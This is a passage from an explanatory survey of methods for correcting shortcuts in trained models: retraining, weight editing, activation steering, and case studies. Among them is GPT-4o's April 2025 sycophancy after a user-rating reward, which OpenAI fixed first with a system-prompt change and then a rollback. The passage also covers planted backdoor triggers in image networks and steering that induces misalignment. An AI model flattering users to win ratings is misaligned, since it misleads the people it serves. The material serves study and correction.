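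Their remedy trains several last layers, each on pictures with one cue altered. It also trains a classifier to estimate which cue is unusual in a new picture, and weights the layers accordingly. On the car test, it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points and kept accuracy on the usual mix at 96.7 per cent. It needs a complete list of the shortcuts and a way to alter each one, but not a shortcut label for each picture.

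### What partial correction can guarantee

Nobody can be sure that a list of shortcuts is complete. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyzes what happens when a team corrects only some of them. The analysis uses a simplified linear model in which each cue points to one of two classes, independently of the other cues once the class is fixed. Ordinary training gives each cue a strength of ln(p/(1−p)), where p is how often the cue agrees with the label. The team "covers" a shortcut by editing every training picture to make the cue random, which brings its strength to zero.

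In one of Alavi's examples, the feature that the model should use is right 80 per cent of the time, and three shortcuts are right 95, 88 and 60 per cent of the time. Their strengths are 1.39 for the proper feature and 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41 for the shortcuts. To score a picture, the model adds the strengths of the cues that point to the true class and subtracts the others. A positive score means a correct prediction. For pictures in which the proper feature is right, the scores include:

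| Shortcuts that mislead | None covered | First covered | First two covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | +0.84 | +3.78 | +1.79 |
| Second only | +2.74 | −0.20 | +1.79 |
| Second and third | +1.93 | −1.01 | +0.98 |
| All three | −3.96 | −1.01 | +0.98 |

Covering the first shortcut turns two groups from right to wrong and corrects none. In those groups, the first shortcut had been pointing to the right class and offsetting the second. In general, covering a shortcut breaks a group if the shortcut was helping there and the group's score was no greater than the shortcut's strength. But the lowest score always rises, here from −3.96 to −1.01, so the accuracy of the worst group never falls as coverage grows. The team doesn't have to cover every shortcut, because every group is classified correctly once the proper feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together.

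In Alavi's model, a gap can widen while the strengths of the uncovered shortcuts stay the same, so a wider gap in the car results doesn't necessarily mean that the network gives more weight to the other shortcut. If shortcuts are correlated, as asthma and wheezing are, retraining can also shift weight from one to the other, as in the refits described earlier.

Experiments with deep networks mostly agree with the theory. Alavi pasted birds onto photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark misled. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5 per cent with neither shortcut covered to 93.4 with the background covered and 98.2 with both covered. In another experiment, with four shortcuts, the theory predicted that accuracy would stay the same as coverage grew in groups whose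 misleading shortcuts were all covered, but it fell by 8.5 points. The proper feature was weak in that experiment, and the other shortcuts had been leading to correct classifications on pictures where it was wrong.

The theory leads to a procedure called PEEL, for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and list possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
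2. Apply each edit to held-out pictures, and have an automatic validator reject results that seem to have changed the object itself.
3. Measure how far each edit moves the model's output, and keep the edits that move it significantly more than harmless ones such as mirroring the picture.
4. Check a random sample of the accepted pictures for each remaining edit, and drop the edit if too many of its pictures no longer match their labels.
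5. Retrain on edited pictures, with a penalty if the prediction changes between a picture and its edited version.
6. Repeat until no remaining edit moves the output more than the harmless ones do.

The fourth step matters because a faulty edit teaches the model to ignore the proper feature. If an edit swaps a landbird for a waterbird but keeps the label, the background may be the only cue that still matches the label. When only the background was covered, a 5 per cent share of such pictures cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. Covering both shortcuts made the network more tolerant of faulty edits.

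In a version that finds its own candidates, an AI model compares pictures that the network gets wrong with pictures it gets right confidently, and suggests what differs. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The second and third rows use this version, and "exact edits" come from a library of the very operations that created each test:

| Method | Birds, two shortcuts | Waterbirds | Cars | Celebrities |
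|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available |
| PEEL, AI-generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| Last layer retrained with group labels | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

PEEL works very well when someone can edit the shortcut exactly, which is rarely possible outside a constructed test. With generated edits, it did worse than last-layer retraining on all four tests, although it needed no group labels. Alavi traces much of this weakness to the editing software, which changed the background type in only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted background edits. For an owner with a few hundred labelled cases, retraining the last layer is probably still the better first attempt.

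But that depends on the early layers already representing the right features. In the four-shortcut experiment, where Alavi trained the network from scratch, the last-layer version of PEEL brought accuracy on the worst group to only 19 per cent, while retraining the whole network brought it to 71 per cent.

### Predictions nobody meant to change

Retraining also changes predictions that have nothing to do with the shortcut. This churn is easy to miss because gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a hospital retrains its pneumonia model to correct the asthma rule, then compares the old and new models on 900 patients without asthma:

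| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 780 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 60 |

The original and retrained models are each wrong about 90 of the 900 patients, so accuracy stays at 90 per cent. But retraining changed the predictions for 60 patients (6.7 per cent), and 30 of those went from correct to wrong, even though the correction concerned other patients. Editing the asthma weight in an ordinary logistic regression would have changed none of the 900 predictions.

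The two models' error rates limit churn but don't determine it. If each model is wrong about 10 per cent of patients and predictions are yes or no, churn can range from zero, if they are wrong about the same patients, to 20 per cent, if they are wrong about entirely different ones. A hospital therefore has to run both models on the same patients and count the predictions that differ. The kidney refit also produced an unrequested change, comparable to churn, by raising estimates for white patients.

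Some churn comes from the changed data or constraints. In neural networks, some also comes from chance, because the starting parameters and the order of training cases are usually random. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks for 20 rounds with the automobile marker, five runs of the same procedure averaged 61.7 per cent accuracy on automobiles, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. An ordinary logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so refitting it to the same records gives the same equation.

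Owners can reduce churn by starting from the old parameters, retraining only some layers, or adding a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues used a mild penalty of this kind, along with the replayed pictures, in their corrections. The old outputs also reflect the shortcut, so too strong a penalty would preserve it.

### Choosing another model that fits as well

The variety that causes churn can also help owners. If many models fit the records about equally well, some may not contain the objectionable rule, and the owners can choose one of those. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues study what they call Rashomon sets, each of which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. For simple, readable models, a program can list or approximate the set, and a doctor can look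 through it for a model whose rules make sense.

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to find a few different neural networks without knowing the shortcut. They train one network, mark the features its output is most sensitive to in each example, and train a second network with a penalty for using them. They then add the second network's most influential features to the marks and train a third, continuing until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the network with the best reasons for its predictions.

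On small artificial images with exactly two valid rules, the first network used one rule, the second used the other, and the third did no better than guessing. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already no longer used the squares and was as accurate as a network trained without them. The last network in the series used the squares again in some cases, so later models aren't always better and someone has to inspect each one.

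A team can't make this choice from the records alone. Alavi shows this for two cues in the simplified model, either of which could be the proper feature while the other is the shortcut. On pictures where the cues disagree, any classifier's accuracy if the first cue is the proper feature and its accuracy if the second is add up to 100 per cent. A team that picks a model for the cue it uses is therefore relying on outside knowledge, just as it would if it edited a weight.

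For asthma, this option would remove the rule but not supply the right risk. In the invented example, the original model has a Brier score of 0.0929. A model that ignores asthma and predicts 10.4 per cent for everyone scores 0.0932, so a margin of 0.001 would include it. The model that predicts 25 per cent for asthmatics scores 0.0969 and falls outside the margin. To include that model, the hospital would have to widen the margin, which would mean accepting a worse fit to its own records and would also let in models that are wrong about asthma in other ways.

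## Editing rules inside neural networks

Retraining changes predictions that nobody meant to change, so the owners of a neural network may prefer to alter only the faulty rule, as the pneumonia team could in its logistic regression. But they first have to find the rule, and a network, unlike the regression, has no list of terms to search.

### Why there is no single term to delete

The pneumonia network received asthma as an input. If that was a single yes-or-no input, eight weights connected it to the eight intermediate units, and an editor could remove the asthma rule by setting those weights to zero. Raising asthmatics' predicted risk to a chosen level is harder, because asthma's effect on the output depends on each patient's other findings.

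An image classifier's inputs are pixel values, so it has no separate input for the shortcut. During training it develops its own way of representing snow, wheels or coloured patches. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers called activations. A concept such as snow usually corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern spread across many of these numbers.

The directions also overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with two activations has room for only two directions at right angles. If it stores three evenly spaced features, each direction lies at 120 degrees to the others, and reading one feature also picks up minus half of any other that is present. This interference does little harm while the features rarely occur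 together, but it makes deletion imprecise, because erasing everything along one direction shortens the other two by 13 per cent.

### Rewriting one association

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) adapts a method that Bau and colleagues developed for editing image-generating networks. The method treats a layer as a memory that stores values under keys. The key k is the pattern of activations that enters the layer at a given location in the image, and the value v is the pattern that comes out. In the simplest case, the layer multiplies the key by a weight matrix W, so v = Wk.

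Suppose a classifier recognises cars on ordinary roads but not on snowy ones. The user takes a picture that shows a road and makes a copy in which snow covers the road. The snowy copy supplies the key k\*, and the original supplies the value v\* that the network produces for a normal road. The edit then changes the weights so that the snowy key leads to the normal value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The added part is a rank-one matrix, so all its rows are multiples of a single list of numbers, C⁻¹k\*. That list determines which keys the edit affects, and Λ determines how their values change. If the layer only multiplies, Λ is (v\* − Wk\*) divided by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which makes W′k\* exactly equal to v\*. For more complicated layers, a program searches for the Λ that comes closest. When the snow covers several places in the picture, the method replaces k\* with the main direction their keys share.

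The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in other pictures, and including it reduces the edit's effect on their values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the snowy road has the key (1, 1) and some other object has the key (1, 0). Without C, the edit would change the other object's value half as much as the snowy road's. If the first number is often large in other pictures' keys, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, then C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1), and the other object's value changes only a tenth as much as the snowy road's.

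### The snow and iPod tests

Santurkar's team edited a network trained on ImageNet, using one picture of a police van in which they had replaced the road with a snow texture. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, although it used only the police van. It barely reduced accuracy on other pictures. Of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet test set, 246 contain snow, and accuracy on them fell from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent, a loss of three images.

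The other test involved a real shortcut. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, classifies many household objects as iPods when they carry a paper label with the word "iPod". The team edited CLIP so that the written word produced the same value as a blank patch. One example, either a photograph of a labelled teapot or a picture of a can opener with the word typed on it, was enough to correct all the errors in the test.

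They compared these edits with fine-tuning, which is retraining that continues from the existing parameters. Fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help with snow. It corrected many of the iPod errors, but only with carefully chosen settings. As side effects, some fine-tuned models came to associate the written word with the class of the training example, and some became worse at recognising actual iPods.

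In a larger experiment, the researchers used software to find objects such as wheels or roads in pictures and change their texture, for example to wood or snow. With three examples from one class, editing often corrected more than 20 per cent of the errors that the new texture caused in other classes. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class used for training but typically caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. This is probably because fine-tuning, unlike editing, uses the class label. A network fine-tuned only on cars with wooden wheels can reduce its error by treating wooden wheels as a sign of a car, which is a new shortcut.

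This comparison is fair for a model owner who has three pictures, but it is weak evidence about retraining in general. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used counterexamples from many classes, along with replayed training pictures.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that a user must know which concept to edit and whether the edit suits every class. Mapping snow to road would be a mistake if some class could be recognised only by its snow. The method makes the network respond to one concept as it already responds to another, so someone editing the pneumonia network would also have to choose which condition's response to use for asthma.

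### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change one weight per class in the last layer. To find it, they copy the network and train only the copy's last layer to recognise the shortcut, such as a water background. They score each connection in that layer by how strongly it responds to the shortcut, how much the copy's error depends on it, and how specific it is to the shortcut. They use these scores to choose a connection, then edit the weight at the same position in the original network.

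If w is the weight and S is the sum of the squares of the other weights for that class, the new weight is

w′ = −(S + 1) / w

This turns the class boundary at right angles to its old position. For a class with the weights 2 and 1, editing the first gives −(1 + 1)/2 = −1, so the feature now counts against the class instead of being deleted. A first weight of 0.1 would have become −20. Because the full edit can be far too strong, the team mixes the edited and original weights, r × w′ + (1 − r) × w, where r sets the strength of the correction. The best r was 13 per cent for the birds and backgrounds of the Waterbirds test and 65 per cent for hair colour in celebrity photographs.

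The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with last-layer retraining for comparison. MetaShift is a test in which cats and dogs appear with different furniture and objects than they did in training.

| Test | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Single-weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| Celebrities | 48.8% | 88.3% | 84.9% |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 72.8% | 78.3% |

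These results are remarkable for such a small change, but the method needs more information than the single weight suggests. Hakemi and colleagues trained the copy on 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled by sex, and on 16,788 pictures for Waterbirds. They count their method among those that need no group labels, because the pictures for the copy can come from anywhere. Yet their rule for choosing r is to stop adjusting it when a different group becomes the worst-performing one, which requires knowing which group each test picture belongs to.

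The edit also fails when no connection in the network is used mostly for the unwanted feature. In another experiment, the team took a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even and tried to remove its ability to classify each digit, one at a time. They succeeded for every digit except 3. The researchers suspect that a 3 has no high-level features that an 8 lacks, so editing a single weight could not remove the ability to classify one without affecting the other.

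### Choosing which layer to edit

Rank-one edits usually change the last layer that extracts features from the picture. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, found that the best layer varies from case to case, and they developed a method to choose it. It starts with a pair of pictures, one with the shortcut and one from which somebody has removed it:

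1. Change the first picture gradually into the second, and measure how much each activation contributes to the change in the network's prediction.
2. Give each layer a score that combines these contributions with the direction in which a rank-one edit would change that layer.
3. Edit the layer with the highest score, so that the picture with the shortcut produces the same values as the cleaned one.
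4. Measure the remaining difference between the predictions and the loss of overall accuracy, and repeat until the difference is small enough or the loss reaches a limit.

The scores are comparable because the contributions in every layer add up to the same total, the difference between the two predictions.

The team tried this on skin-lesion photographs with the coloured-patch shortcut that Le and colleagues had studied. They made ten cleaned pictures by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph.

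| Correction | Accuracy with patches | Accuracy without patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 61.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned pictures | 64.5% | 53.0% | 11.5 |
| Last feature layer edited | 64.5% | 60.0% | 4.5 |
| Chosen layers edited | 62.5% | 61.0% | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the rank-one edit, and choosing the layer adds three points. The edit removed the accuracy gained from the patches but didn't make the network better at judging skin. Accuracy on pictures without patches stayed at about 61 per cent.

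The method also corrected planted shortcuts. The researchers trained a network on small photographs with a hidden trigger that made it predict a chosen wrong class 99.9 per cent of the time. Editing with one cleaned picture reduced this to 1.3 per cent with almost no loss of overall accuracy, while fine-tuning on one picture left it at 73 per cent. On the larger ImageNet pictures, editing with one picture reduced the trigger's success from 87 to 1.6 per cent but lowered overall accuracy by 2.3 points, a larger drop than from editing the last layer alone. With 20 pictures, the drop almost disappeared.

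Yang and colleagues argue that such corrections are easier than teaching a network about something new, such as snowy roads. A network that has learned from pictures with and without the shortcut already produces the right values for pictures without it, so the edit only has to map the other pictures to those values. The pneumonia network doesn't meet this condition, because it never learned a correct response for asthmatics sent home.

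### Where shortcuts sit

An edit to one layer is most convincing if the rule is in that layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether shortcuts are located in particular layers. They used three shortcuts: a digit in the corner of each picture that matched the picture's class, the Waterbirds backgrounds, and the link between sex and hair colour in the celebrity photographs. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers, then trained one version on pictures with the shortcut and another on clean pictures, where the cue did not predict the class. The versions could share blocks during training, so the researchers could combine blocks trained on clean pictures with blocks trained on pictures with the shortcut.

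No single block explained the shortcut. When one block came from the clean version and the other five learned from pictures with corner digits, the best choice of block prevented between 49 and 76 per cent of the extra errors, depending on the network. In the reverse experiment, putting one block from the skewed version into an otherwise clean network never caused more than 10 per cent of the extra errors.

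The earlier blocks mostly encode the shortcut, and the last block causes most of what Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting, in which the network stops using the proper features. When they kept the first five blocks from the skewed version and trained only the last block on clean pictures, between 67 and 88 per cent of the extra errors disappeared. This fits the success of retraining only the last layer. The remaining errors probably come from proper features that the earlier blocks never learned to represent well, and editing the last layer cannot restore those features.

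These results weaken the idea that an edit finds and removes the rule. But an edit can stop a shortcut from affecting predictions without removing every trace of it, because everything the network computes has to pass through the last layer. The single-weight edit probably works this way. The earlier layers still represent the water behind the bird, and later training could make the network use it again.

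The layers that encoded a shortcut also varied. One network encoded about 80 per cent of the corner-digit shortcut in its second and third blocks, while all four networks encoded most of the sex shortcut in the fifth block. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that corrections aimed at particular layers should depend on the data and the type of network. They tested only image networks and shortcuts they had created or strengthened.

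### Switching off features that a person judges irrelevant

All these methods begin with a known shortcut. But in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, which lets a person look for shortcuts among the features a network uses. It depends on a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Each feature is meant to stand for something a person can recognise, which a single activation seldom does.

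Their classifier read short biographies and decided whether the person was a professor or a nurse. It was a simple last layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could use sex as a shortcut to the profession. SHIFT corrected it in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output, and keep the ones with a large effect. There were 67.
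2. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, look at the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promoted words associated with women.
3. Set those features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If desired, retrain the last layer on the same training data.

They tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

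| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with sex | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Agreement of 50 per cent means the output is unrelated to sex. The original classifier had mostly learned to tell men from women. With the features off and the last layer retrained, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

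The retraining used the original data, in which sex still predicted the profession perfectly. Without the edit, retraining would have taught the classifier the same shortcut again. The edit switched off the features, so the last layer had little information about sex to learn from and had to make better use of what remained. Neither the edit nor the retraining would have worked as well alone.

Shi and colleagues list several reasons for caution. SHIFT has been demonstrated on one dataset with one shortcut, and the person judging the features knew the task and what an irrelevant signal would look like. The method therefore relies on human judgement instead of labelled counterexamples. The researchers also didn't compare it with a simpler edit, erasing a single direction for sex. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, switching off 43 of 46 features raised accuracy in the worst group only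 from 18.2 to 50.0 per cent, and retraining the last layer then raised it to 92.9 per cent. But the choice of features mattered, because switching off the same number at random had almost no effect in either model.

The human judgements are limited by the quality of the features. The autoencoders for Pythia missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut could lie in the part they missed. Features can also have gaps. Shi and colleagues describe one in Gemma that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for that word has taken over the role. A person who switched off the first feature would think they had removed the response to all words beginning with S, but the feature for "short" would still be active.

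People also find meaning where there is none. In an older experiment with a different language model, which the survey also covers, annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences. They found one in 80 per cent of the sets that most strongly activated a single unit, 82 per cent of the sets that most strongly activated a random direction, and only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature that way. SHIFT has some protection against this problem because its first step measures each feature's effect on the output.

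### Steering a language model while it runs

Owners of a language model can also steer it, which means changing its activations each time it runs without changing its weights. They collect the activations for two contrasting sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that they can add, subtract or erase as the model runs. Steering is a post-hoc edit, but like an output override, it works only while switched on.

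Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used it to correct bias in hiring. They gave language models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of race or sex and asked whether to interview the candidate. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed the bias, but this failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men by up to 12 percentage points, even though every prompt warned against bias. The models' written reasoning was neutral and showed no sign of the bias.

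The researchers then computed a direction u for race and another for sex, using a separate set of artificial examples. For each direction they found the average position of the two groups and the midpoint b between them. While the model read a CV, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, the edit moves every candidate to the midpoint, 2. This is close to Pope and Sydnor's method of setting a forbidden variable to the same value for everyone. Using the midpoint matters here too, because setting the position to zero damaged some models so badly that they could no longer give a valid answer.

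The edit reduced the difference in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, where most students are Black. Removing names from the CVs would not have helped in those cases. In settings that had shown no bias before the edit, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

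Karvonen and Marks make a good case that editing is more reliable than instructions for this purpose. But editing requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a commercial model would depend on the supplier to do it. The tests covered binary contrasts in race and sex, and the method may be harder to apply to traits that don't divide into two clear groups.

### What steering costs

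Steering often makes a model worse at other things. A common measure of this is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In the hiring experiments, the edit lowered the scores of Gemma-2 and Mistral by less than half a point, but lowered those of the Gemma-3 models by between 1 and 3.7 points.

The damage to a model's general abilities can be much greater. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a method that lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points when steering it towards honesty, but did little harm when steering it towards compassion. The method corrects only text that falls on the wrong side of a boundary, but in this model ordinary, harmless text fell on the dishonest side, so the method altered that too. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), one way of computing a direction reduced a small Llama-2 model's MMLU accuracy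 from 66 to 49 per cent, while another, aimed at the same behaviour, left it unchanged. Both had almost no effect on a Qwen model. An edit that is harmless in one model may therefore be harmful in another.

Newer methods are designed to limit the damage directly. *CANS* (2026) describes a steering method that limits how much it disturbs the model's general behaviour. In a safety test on Llama-3, the method reduced general ability by 3.56 points, compared with 8.56 for an earlier method that controlled the target behaviour about equally well.

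Instructions sometimes do better than steering. In a comparison that Shi and colleagues discuss, researchers tried to make models include a given concept in their answers while staying fluent and following the user's request. On a scale from 0 to 2, written instructions scored 0.894 and steering with a difference of averages scored 0.239. This is consistent with the hiring result, because a request to mention something is easy to put into words, but ignoring something it has already read requires a model to suppress an influence that it may not report. Removing a shortcut usually requires this kind of suppression.

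Finding a feature is also easier than controlling a model through it. Shi and colleagues describe attempts to erase concepts from image generators by steering them away from the relevant features. The features located the concepts well, but between 43 and 61 per cent of the pictures had visible faults, compared with 1 or 2 per cent normally. For one method, the share of faulty pictures fell from 57 to 16 per cent when the features were used only to detect the affected parts of the picture, which were then replaced.

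Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so testing the weights alone will miss its effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that some steering directions, taken from models fine-tuned on insecure examples, caused broad misbehaviour in a model whose weights were unchanged. The paper recommends that safety tests include the steering a company uses.

### Steering during training

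*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared steering a finished model with steering it during training. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can compute one from a description of the trait alone, by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Subtracting the vector from a finished model's activations suppresses the trait.

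Steering during training instead adds the unwanted trait. Suppose the training examples show a flattery level of 3, on an invented scale, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the parameters until they produce a level of 3. If the steering vector supplies the 3 during training, there is little pressure on the parameters to change in that direction, and the model's flattery level returns to near 0 when the owners remove the vector.

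Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on data that encouraged bad traits. Steering afterwards reduced the traits, but the models' MMLU scores fell as the steering got stronger. Steering during training limited the traits and preserved more of the models' general ability. However, an owner who discovers the trait in a model already in use would have to repeat the training to use this method.

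Internal directions can also guide the choice of training data. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a small Gemma model on a mixture of secure and insecure examples and counted its harmful answers to test questions. Removing the half of the data whose features lay closest to toxic ones reduced the count from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing half at random, and about as well as using another language model to choose what to remove. The method corrects the model by retraining it on different data, and uses the model's internals only to decide which data to leave out.

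### When the rule is an expert's judgement

Edits seem to work best on a narrow association, such as one involving a word on a piece of paper. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried something broader, which was to make a language model score business proposals as a particular expert would. For nine experts, they compared a weight edit with fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

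The edit did better than fine-tuning for five of the experts, by between 0.5 and 5 points. Fine-tuning did better for the other four, in one case by almost 26 points (45.9 against 20.3 per cent). Lin and colleagues conclude that editing suits small adjustments, and that a model needs training if its scores are far from the expert's.

Including the experts' own explanations of their criteria in the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. The experts had written their explanations after scoring the proposals, so they may have been describing reasons they hadn't used. This result is a reason for caution about correcting a model by writing down an expert's rule, but it applies less to the asthma rule. A doctor who says that asthma is dangerous is stating a fact about patients that others can check, rather than describing a personal style of judgement.

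### OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to correct a shortcut in GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, after an update made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The aim was to reward good answers, but a rating records whether the user liked the answer, and agreeing with the user is a shortcut to a high rating.

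OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The new instructions could take effect within hours because they did not change the model's parameters, but this also left the learned tendency in place. The hiring experiments show how easily such instructions can fail when the context changes. The rollback removed the tendency that the update had introduced, but it also removed anything useful in the update and restored any faults in the old version. It was possible only because the fault was new and OpenAI had kept a version without it. The pneumonia team could not roll back in this way because it had no earlier network trained on different records.

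OpenAI's usual checks before the release had not stopped it. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

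## Whether a correction removes an error or hides it

OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure flattery. Owners who have just corrected a model can make the opposite mistake and test only for the fault they already know about. The main argument against post-hoc edits starts from this danger:

1. A bad rule that somebody notices is a symptom of how the training data arose.
2. The same cause has usually produced other bad rules that nobody has noticed.
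3. Editing the visible rule removes the symptom that drew attention to the cause.
4. People then stop looking, and the other rules stay in the model.

If all four claims hold, an edited model can be more dangerous than the original, because it is nearly as faulty but looks sound. The pneumonia researchers also gave up their neural networks because they feared unseen rules. The evidence for the argument is strong on how data affect models but much weaker on what people do after a repair.

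### One cause, several bad rules

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to review job applicants' résumés. The experimental tool gave each candidate one to five stars, according to Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the work. The tool had learned to look for résumés like those in its training data. ACLU's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* argues that such a tool is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Amazon's tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges that presumably few Amazon engineers had attended.

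Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that Amazon's hiring tool preferred "masculine" language. In 2015, Amazon edited the tool to treat women-related terms as neutral. By early 2017, Amazon had abandoned the tool because it could not ensure that the tool would not learn other ways to discriminate.

An invented example shows how much such an edit can leave behind. Suppose the tool subtracts 0.8 points for the word "women's", which appears on 20 per cent of women's résumés, and 0.6 points for a women's college, which appears on 10 per cent. It also adds 0.3 points for a verb that 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women use. The average gap between men and women is

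0.8 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.31

Setting the penalty for "women's" to zero reduces the gap to 0.15. If the engineers then add the word to a résumé, the score doesn't change, so the edit passes that test even though almost half the gap remains.

This supports the claim that bad rules come in groups, but it also limits the claim that an edit removes the symptom. The engineers could still find the remaining 0.15 difference by comparing the average scores of men and women. They would lose the warning only if they had relied on the one word for it.

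The Amazon case also counts against the claim that people stop looking, because the company kept worrying about other rules after the edit. However, Amazon may have lost little by giving up the tool. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the tool was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. A company with a profitable tool might have been easier to reassure. Retraining on the same résumés would not have helped either, because they were the source of all these rules.

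### Using the visible rule as a lead

If people can tell from a rule what caused it, they can also look for the cause's other effects. Once the doctors had attributed the asthma rule to fast treatment, the obvious next question was which other patients doctors treat fast. Those include patients with chest pain or chronic lung disease, and Caruana and colleagues came to suspect the model's rules for both. Similarly, the drop in predicted risk above age 100 probably came from a shortage of very old patients, so an editor should check the other parts of the model's curves where there are few patients.

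A doctor can look at every term in a GAM in an afternoon or two. The possibility of hidden errors is therefore a fairly weak argument against editing a readable model whose owners have read the rest of it. Correlated variables can still hide part of an error, since the wheezing term may capture part of the asthma pattern.

Owners of a neural network have no such list. They may know the cause of a fault and still be unable to find its other effects, and the whac-a-mole experiments showed that correcting one shortcut can make another do more damage. The argument is strongest for neural networks, but it applies to any correction of a single known fault, whether the owners edit the network, override it or retrain it.

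### Google Photos and the word "gorilla"

Google's correction of its photo app is the best-known case of a stopgap that became permanent. Within a few months of its release in May 2015, Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) recounts that a Google executive announced the app would no longer apply the label. He also promised longer-term work on label wording and image recognition, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Google attributed the error to having too few photos of Black people in its training data.

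The block overrode the app's output. *Wired* tested the app in 2018, and its article, preserved by the AI Incident Database, reports that a spokesperson confirmed Google still censored "gorilla" and also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". In the test, searching for "African american" brought up only a picture of grazing antelope, and "black man" brought up black-and-white pictures of people. Those failures may have come from how the app handled words rather than faces, but Google had promised to work on both.

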